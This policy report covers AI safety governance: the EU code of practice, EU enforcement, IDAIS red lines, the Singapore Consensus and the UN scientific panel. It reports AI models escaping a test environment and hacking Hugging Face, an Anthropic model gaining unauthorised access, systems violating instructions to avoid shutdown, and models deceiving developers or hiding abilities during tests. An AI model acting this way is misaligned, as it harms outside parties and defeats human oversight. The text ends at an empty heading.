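The AI Office gave the drafting to independent chairs and vice-chairs, although the Act would have allowed companies to do most of it, with academics and civil society in a supporting role. The office looked for expertise, independence, a spread of countries and a balance of men and women, according to the notice reprinted in Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Unlike in the expert group of 2018, companies could only comment on the text and refuse to sign it at the end.

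| Working group | Subject | Chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, law professor |
| 2 | Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald, AI researcher |
| 3 | Technical measures to reduce risks | Yoshua Bengio |
| 4 | Risk management and governance inside companies | Marietje Schaake, former member of the European Parliament |

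Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, was one of Bengio's two vice-chairs, so the group could easily draw on that report's evidence.

About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, academics, copyright holders, civil society organisations and national officials. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and Oliver, Peukert and colleagues asked for written comments by noon on 28 November, which left participants only two weeks. The European Commission confirmed that model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave companies privileged access while most other participants sat in online meetings with hundreds of people. The drafters needed to know how companies test their models, which few outsiders could tell them, but the workshops also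 gave companies more chances to argue for weaker duties.

### Loss of control through the drafts

The first draft of the code listed six systemic risks that every company would have to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination (DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*). The list included both Bengio's main worry and Dignum's.

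In the second draft, published in December, the chairs mostly clarified the text and added detail, including indicators for measuring whether a company was keeping its commitments. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025, omitted the indicators and contained 16 commitments for providers of the riskiest models. It also divided the risks into a compulsory list and an optional one, and moved discrimination to the optional list.

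| | Loss of control | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Listed as a systemic risk | Listed as a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Compulsory | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Compulsory | Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, then judge for themselves whether any is systemic |

In the final chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) kept four compulsory risks: weapons risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They moved automated AI research, previously a separate risk, into the definition of loss of control, since a model that improves other models might escape supervision more easily. They also cut the commitments from 16 to ten, partly by merging them.

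A company that follows the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* deals with loss of control roughly as follows:

1. It includes the risk in its assessment even if it considers the danger remote, and describes how the model could bring it about.
2. It tests the model for relevant abilities, such as copying itself, and for tendencies such as deceiving its testers. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
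3. It compares the result with risk levels that it defined in advance, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or does not release it.
5. It explains its decision in a report to the AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release.

The third step is the weak point because the company sets its own levels, as in the frontier safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had such frameworks, so they could accept this part of the code without changing their methods much. The code added a regulator who receives the report and can ask questions about it.

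Bengio deserves only part of the credit for making loss of control a risk that must be assessed under the code. Samwald's group was responsible for identifying risks, while Bengio's worked on ways to reduce them. Legislators had already mentioned problems of control briefly in a recital of the Act, but the drafters turned that mention into a procedure that engineers can carry out.

### Complaints from industry and civil society

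Companies objected that the code went beyond the Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said so when he announced that Meta would not sign. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby, had made the same complaint about the third draft's provisions on outside assessment of models. The industry had a reasonable case on this point. According to a recital in the Act, companies can test their models internally or through independent outsiders, but the code's drafters generally expect outside evaluation. Under the final version, a company can skip it if the new model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

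The chairs were also under pressure over timing. They had been due to finish in May 2025, and by then businesses were asking the Commission to postpone the Act itself. The Commission refused at that stage (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause.

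Civil society organisations thought the drafters had given up too much. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, criticised the third draft for making it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the process that month because it thought the code did too little to protect access to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a code could not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed.

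Both sides could appeal to the Act's definition of systemic risk. It covers negative effects on fundamental rights, which supports the critics. But the risk must also be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and small, old models can discriminate too. That is a fair reason to treat discrimination differently from loss of control, which seems to require a very capable system. It is a weaker reason to treat discrimination differently from manipulation, which remained compulsory to assess although weaker models can also manipulate people. The recital that mentions control also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, so legislators apparently had both in mind.

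It is hard to tell who asked for the change, because most comments on the drafts never became public. Companies wanted a shorter code with fewer duties, and making some risks optional helped achieve that. Some chairs may also have believed that a company would do better work on four risks than on a long list.

The chairs responded mainly by revising the code. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues conceded that "additional time for consultation and deliberation" was needed. They then partly addressed the criticism by requiring companies to consider fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, when looking for systemic risks. A company can still conclude that risks to these rights are not systemic. The chairs could answer industry's objections by pointing out that nobody has to sign. Their statement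 on the final text, reprinted on the Future of Life Institute's page *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes the code as voluntary and the chairs as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, two members of the European Parliament who oversee the AI Act's implementation, welcomed the finished code as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

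### Who signed, and what signing means

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is for those whose models pose systemic risk.

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office then mainly checks whether the company keeps its commitments. The European Commission can also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. In practice, it must work out its own method and persuade the regulator that the method is good enough. A company therefore gains little freedom by refusing to sign, and the code influences even companies that reject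 it, because officials will probably compare any alternative with it.

The European Commission announced 26 signatories to the code on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews (2025). A later version of the Commission's list has 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the list, although Chinese developers make many of the best models that anyone can download.

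Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it "supports AI safety" but considered other parts of the code, particularly those on copyright, an overreach. Bengio and the safety researchers had written the part that xAI found easiest to accept. Copyright rules can immediately cost a developer money or deprive it of training data, while the safety chapter largely requires work that the leading laboratories had already said they would do.

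### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models in the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

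The AI Office has few people for this work. In June, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The first serious test came in July 2026, just before the powers took effect, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In a separate case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Under the code, a company has two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving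 the problem (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)).

In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, Gao (2026) reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. But according to Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Herbosch thinks the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require companies to report similar ones in future.

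On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August was "very cooperative" and that officials now expect companies to have their documents ready.

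By October the questions were more pointed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Dublin that they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

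Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed, and a court may eventually have to decide. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the regulator therefore has no power over the escapes (Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*). However, the Act also requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from a model's development. The lawyers' reading would exclude a company's tests of a powerful new model without its usual safeguards, which is perhaps when loss of control is most likely. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model that customers were already using.

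In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices, and asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Its known enforcement so far consists of such requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell joined an open letter that month urging EU leaders to go further if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for enough public expertise to check those declarations. This is probably the code's most important practical weakness. Officials can see from a report that a company tested for loss of control, but they need access to the model and skilled staff to judge the tests.

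### The scientific panel of independent experts

Some of that skill is supposed to come from a panel of scientists that the AI Act created. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Each EU country has at least one member, no nationality has more than three, and at least 80 per cent of members come from the EU and its close European partners. The panel advises the AI Office on enforcing European law. It is separate from the UN scientific panel, although Bengio is a member of both.

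Three other drafters of the code are also members: Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. Researchers who wrote the code can therefore advise on whether companies comply with it. They are well placed to interpret the text, but they may be slow to notice its faults.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. Members can issue one by simple majority if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category but hasn't been placed there. The panel cannot order a company to do anything, but after an alert the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes. One third of the members can also ask the Commission to request information from a company,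 though the AI Office may refuse (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

Panel members have already had some influence on enforcement. The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October to discuss loss of control, and members then contributed questions to the information requests for OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment and whether the EU was affected, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Few advisers on AI have had such direct access to companies' information. The AI Office can fine a company for a misleading answer, whereas the UN's experts and the International AI Safety Report rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

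Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and must serve in a personal capacity without instructions from anyone. They must declare any interest that could compromise their impartiality or reasonably appear to do so, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update the declaration when something changes (European Commission (2025)). The Commission publishes the declarations.

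In September 2024, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, warned the Commission that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and university research to influence regulators indirectly. The Act tells the AI Office to manage conflicts of interest, but in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Shrishak and Ryan argued that this was not enough and that the panel should include only people who had no conflicts. Earlier that year, the EU's highest court had ruled against the Commission in a case about a medicine because the experts involved were not objectively impartial, and they argued that an AI company could challenge a decision on the same grounds. They suggested that experts with ties to industry could instead join the Act's advisory forum, where companies are represented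 openly.

Their advice would be difficult to apply strictly in this field, because people often learn to test advanced models by working for or with the companies that build them. Panel member Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Neither tie shows bias, and both men probably know more about the laboratories' weaknesses than most professors do. But if the Commission fines a company on the panel's advice, the company's lawyers will certainly check the members' declarations of interest for conflicts.

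## Meetings of Chinese and Western AI scientists

No Chinese company is listed as a signatory to the EU's code of practice, although Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. Limits on frontier AI would achieve little without both China and the United States, but their governments distrust each other. A group of scientists has therefore met privately since October 2023 to find out what both sides might accept. Russell and Bengio founded these International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two computer scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao won the Turing Award in 2000, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu.

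### Unofficial diplomacy and Pugwash

Diplomats call such unofficial contacts "track two". Professors, retired officials and others who cannot commit a government discuss a problem in private and then tell officials at home what they learned. They can try out an idea without anyone treating it as an offer. If the problem is technical, they can also settle some of the facts before governments start to bargain.

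Nuclear scientists held similar meetings at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in a Canadian village. American and Soviet participants discussed topics such as how to detect a secret nuclear test. Their agreement was not binding, and a US-Soviet treaty on missile defences came only after years of official negotiation.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* compares the AI scientists' work to Cold War coordination among scientists and governments, which it says "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The AI scientists' task is harder, partly because private companies own most frontier AI. AI is also harder to monitor, since satellites could count missile sites but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its owner is training.

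### The five dialogues

IDAIS covers the first four meetings in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, covers the fifth in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Risks from advanced AI | Coordinated research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks |
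| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | A ban on developing AI with certain dangerous abilities |
| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcement | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Compulsory testing and monitoring, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks using AI | Tests before release, restricted access, shared warnings, screening of DNA orders |

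The first meeting ended the day before the Bletchley summit. Karine Perset of the OECD signed its statement. Geoffrey Hinton, former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, and the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined in Beijing. A researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Of the six researchers this reference follows, only Russell and Bengio signed any of the first four statements.

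In Beijing, 24 experts agreed on five red lines, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In plain words, they wanted no AI system to:

- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- act to gain undue power or influence;
- give substantial help to people who want to build weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- mislead its developers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

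The other red lines depend on the one on deception, because a regulator who cannot trust the tests cannot enforce any of the lines. The red line on cyberattacks was the first that AI models clearly approached or crossed. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, though people can argue about whether the damage was serious enough to count as crossing the line.

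In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement, proposing that developers show their national authorities that a system would not cross the Beijing lines. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, says governments could press one another by making access to their markets depend on common standards. The news site Futurism objected that the signatories were clear about remedies but vague about the risks and how they might arise. The Beijing list partly answers that objection, but the scientists also left open which international body would do the work, and governments could argue about that for years.

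The signatories had earlier only predicted deception, but by the Shanghai meeting they wrote that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They also wanted an international body to coordinate standards and check compliance with red lines.

All four founders attended the London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The participants expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo tests, and its developer might have to delay the release. They wanted this in a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They also asked governments to require companies that synthesise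 DNA and similar material to screen every order.

The subject was well chosen because criminals and terrorists threaten both the United States and China, so the two governments can cooperate against them without resolving their own rivalry. The signatories said much less about hacking by states, of which the two governments accuse each other. Some of their requests would still require difficult changes. They considered delays particularly important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so they would have to change their practice more than most American companies.

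### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has brought together many of the same people for the easier task of agreeing on what safety researchers should study. The first meeting, in April 2025, produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025), which builds on the International AI Safety Report. The participants divided the field into three layers of protection: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. If one layer fails, the next may still prevent harm.

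A second meeting followed in May 2026. Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev led the writing of the new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. All four IDAIS founders were on the steering committee, and Tallinn contributed.

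The scientists added a fourth layer, societal resilience, because misuse had increased so much that prevention alone was clearly not enough. This layer includes repairing vulnerable software faster. Another priority is testing models that can recognise a test and hide what they can do. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, including giving an agent access only to what it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

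The case for cooperation is that rivals lose little by sharing safety methods. If a Chinese laboratory finds a reliable way to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen, an American company can use it without gaining much commercially. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, since a good test of a model's hacking ability can also help a developer improve that ability. Casper and Mindermann exclude sensitive intellectual property from their case for sharing.

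The contributors stress that the Singapore Consensus is "not a policy document", which probably helped officials and company employees take part. Casper and Mindermann also concede that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases, developers lacked a strong enough incentive to use the methods, and agreement on a research agenda does not provide one.

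### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly in New York, campaigners asked governments to reach an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026. They wanted the lines to be clear and verifiable, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They announced the appeal in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The lead organisers came from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Russell's research centre at Berkeley also helped.

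The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched with the support of more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations. By July 2026 it had the support of more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations. Signatories include the four IDAIS founders, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair on the UN scientific panel. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed as an individual. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed as a company, but none of the large American developers did.

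The organisers do not endorse any particular red line, but they give examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and prohibiting autonomous weapons, social scoring and AI systems that pose as people. The last three were among the four red lines deleted in Brussels in 2018. Leaving the choice to governments made it easier to collect signatures but postponed the hardest part, which is agreeing on the red lines.

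Even sympathetic experts have found it difficult to agree on specific red lines. Participants at a workshop in Athens identified seven areas for possible red lines, from children's safety and human rights to loss of control and military escalation. But they did not fully agree on the specific proposals, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Governments with opposing interests would need much longer to agree, and the campaign gave them 15 months.

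### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement the campaign wanted. The EU's prohibitions are binding, but they apply only to AI placed on the market or used in Europe. Governments also seem to have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before a UN meeting on AI governance in July, governments were the only group to put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

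The United States and China did start to talk officially about AI risks again. Their leaders met three times in 2026 before December.

| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to begin new talks on AI safety |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | An understanding, described by the American side, that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

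The official American and Chinese announcements in September were almost identical, though the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence". The American side wants a channel through which each government can quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

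In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi Jinping called for cooperation to keep the technology under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

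Bessent's version is the closest the two governments have come to a new red line, but it is very loose. Under it, an officer could approve an attack and then let drones choose each target, because a human would still have been involved in launching the operation. Bessent spoke on 20 November, the day American delegates in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

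### Similar texts and possible influence

The incident channel resembles what the scientists requested. In Venice they called on experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting, and in London they said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The London meeting took place only weeks before the leaders agreed to new talks. However, both ideas are much older than the dialogues. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and incident reporting is routine in aviation and cybersecurity. The Hugging Face attack in July also gave officials a new reason to want a channel, regardless of what the scientists had recommended.

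In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a separate unofficial dialogue between Americans and Chinese on AI and national security. That dialogue is older than IDAIS and dealt more directly with military questions. Anyone who credits unofficial diplomacy with the Shenzhen understanding would have to consider this dialogue before IDAIS.

The Beijing red lines have a closer match in a Chinese document. Six months after the meeting, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework that included the danger that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Two of these three ideas were on the scientists' list, which they had presented to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to IDAIS. It is therefore plausible that the list influenced the framework. But OpenAI had already published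 tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, in March 2023, and the drafters could have taken the ideas from there.

The dialogues cannot have had much influence in two other cases that the Global Call's organisers cite. One is an agreement between the United States and China to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi announced in November 2024. Nuclear command was not among the five Beijing red lines. The other is a non-binding text in which all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation, rejected social scoring and mass surveillance. UNESCO adopted it in 2021, two years before the first dialogue.

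### National loyalties

A statement signed by Yao and Bengio does not commit China or Canada to anything. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that meetings led by scientists can make safety less political, partly because scientists are more comfortable than politicians admitting uncertainty. But it concedes that some scientists bring political bias to their work and, like Haas, warns that policymakers can use experts for their own purposes.

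Some participants are close to their governments. Fu Ying was a senior diplomat, employees of a Chinese state research institute signed the Shanghai statement, and British officials signed the Beijing one. These ties make it harder to treat a statement as purely scientific, but they also make the meetings more useful, because officials are more likely to listen to someone they trust. Soviet scientists likewise needed their government's permission to attend Pugwash, and their Western colleagues valued them partly because they could report back to Moscow.

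National loyalty may have more effect on what the participants leave out. The Beijing list did not include mass surveillance, censorship or autonomous weapons, each of which would have been awkward for at least one government. The organisers could fairly reply that they set out to discuss catastrophic risks, and that a list that included state surveillance would probably have had no Chinese signatories. Their choice made agreement on loss of control possible, but it meant the participants said little about how governments themselves use AI.

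Governments may also support such contacts to learn about each other's AI work. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have argued that talks on AI safety give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials can learn about American laboratories in the same way. Both governments therefore have a reason to keep talking even if neither intends to accept a red line.

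IDAIS describes the scientists' meetings with senior Chinese officials after the dialogues in Beijing and Shanghai, but no similar meeting with serving American officials. Unlike the American nuclear strategists, who won over their own government first, the AI scientists have not yet persuaded the administration in Washington.

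## From the UN advisory body to the UN scientific panel

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 people to a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Virginia Dignum and Jaan Tallinn were members, as was Marietje Schaake, who later helped draft the EU's code of practice. Guterres wanted proposals that all 193 UN member states could accept, although very few of them have a company that can train a leading AI model.

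The advisory body finished its work in September 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its members recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue open to every government. They also wanted an exchange on technical standards, a network to train officials, a global fund for poorer countries, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They considered an international agency with its own powers but did not recommend one for the time being.

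Three days after the report came out, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to both the panel and the dialogue. Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months, so the final report can hardly have persuaded them, though the advisory body's interim report of December 2023 came early enough to influence the drafts. Others had proposed a scientific panel before the advisory body existed, so the body probably deserves credit mainly for attaching a widely shared idea to the UN. Its 39 members issued a common text, so it is hard to credit any part of it to Dignum or Tallinn personally.

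### What the General Assembly kept

Governments took another 11 months to settle the details. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the panel and the dialogue without a vote (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

| Advisory body, 2024 | General Assembly, 2025 |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel that reports every year | Kept, with 40 members appointed for three years |
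| A digest every quarter on AI and development, and extra reports on new risks | Thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue once a year |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Not created |
| A global fund for AI | Not created |

The Assembly kept the two proposals that commit governments to very little, the panel and the dialogue, and left out those that needed a budget. It also limited both to non-military uses of AI. Developing countries had wanted more help building their own capacity. Iraq's delegate, speaking for them, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up their priorities. The EU had cared most about the panel's scientific independence.

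Outside researchers had hoped the panel would report faster. A first draft of the resolution in March 2025 called for "timely and responsive outputs", including one annual report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each working group publish a report and an update six months later, with special reports on urgent topics. Governments made only the annual report compulsory.

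Member states also left the panel's working methods vague because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they could not agree on detailed principles. The UN's panels on climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of member states, which decides how to handle conflicts of interest and how to approve reports. The AI panel has no plenary, which has the advantage that governments cannot edit its findings, but also means that nobody was required to write such rules down before the experts started work.

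### Forty members and a recorded vote

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men, about one in 65 applicants, with no more than two from any country.

The Assembly was expected to approve his list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, 117 states voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

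Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution itself pass without a vote. Its complaint about regulation seems exaggerated, since the panel cannot regulate and is not allowed even to recommend regulation. But a shared assessment can make it easier to agree on shared rules, and many of the panel's supporters hope that it will. The American vote did not affect the panel's membership, which includes two Americans and two Chinese among its 40 experts.

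Other governments raised the question of independence on the same day. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Some members work for AI companies, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*). The panel also includes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, a former member of the EU expert group.

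At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa, who is from the Philippines, shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and is best known for her work on disinformation. This time, fellow experts rather than a government chose Bengio. He has less power in this role than he has over the *International AI Safety Report*, because he has to find wording that 40 people from 37 countries can accept.

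### Writing the first report

The panel had four months between that meeting and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In a June briefing to the General Assembly, Bengio described how the panel used that time (United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)). The members divided the subject among seven working groups and ranked the groups they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. In April the members met in Madrid, where they settled the structure and set up a smaller editorial group, open to any member, for urgent decisions.

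Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half. She told the Assembly that differences between nations had caused less trouble than she expected, although there were moments of "hair-tearing frustration". She said governments should read the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because experts who have to agree move towards the centre and the most disputed findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

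Consensus softens claims about AI's benefits as well as warnings about its dangers. A member who expected AI to transform medicine within a few years would also have had to accept more cautious wording. Readers cannot tell from a consensus text which members wanted stronger language, or whether they wanted it about benefits or dangers.

### What the panel found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. At the launch, Ressa summarized it in three points: progress is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed.

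The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study of AI progress in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Ressa added the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI. The best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The panel's data end in May 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since.

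The panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but most governments lack the expertise to examine the most capable models. Language adds to the inequality, because developers train and optimise current models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

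The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. It reports laboratory cases in which systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and says models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. Governments often require human oversight of AI, but nobody has defined it in a way that an inspector could measure.

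The panel said it does not know whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, what will happen to jobs overall, or how much AI helps people who want to cause a pandemic. It counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found little evidence of whether they work. This lack of evidence is awkward for everyone in the field, including researchers who have spent years arguing for particular instruments.

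The panel took up most of the subjects that Bengio's team had dropped from the 2026 safety report, along with children's safety and mental health. It had to fit them all into a short document, so many get only a few paragraphs. The panel promises separate briefs on some of them, including child safety and the environment.

### What the panel left out

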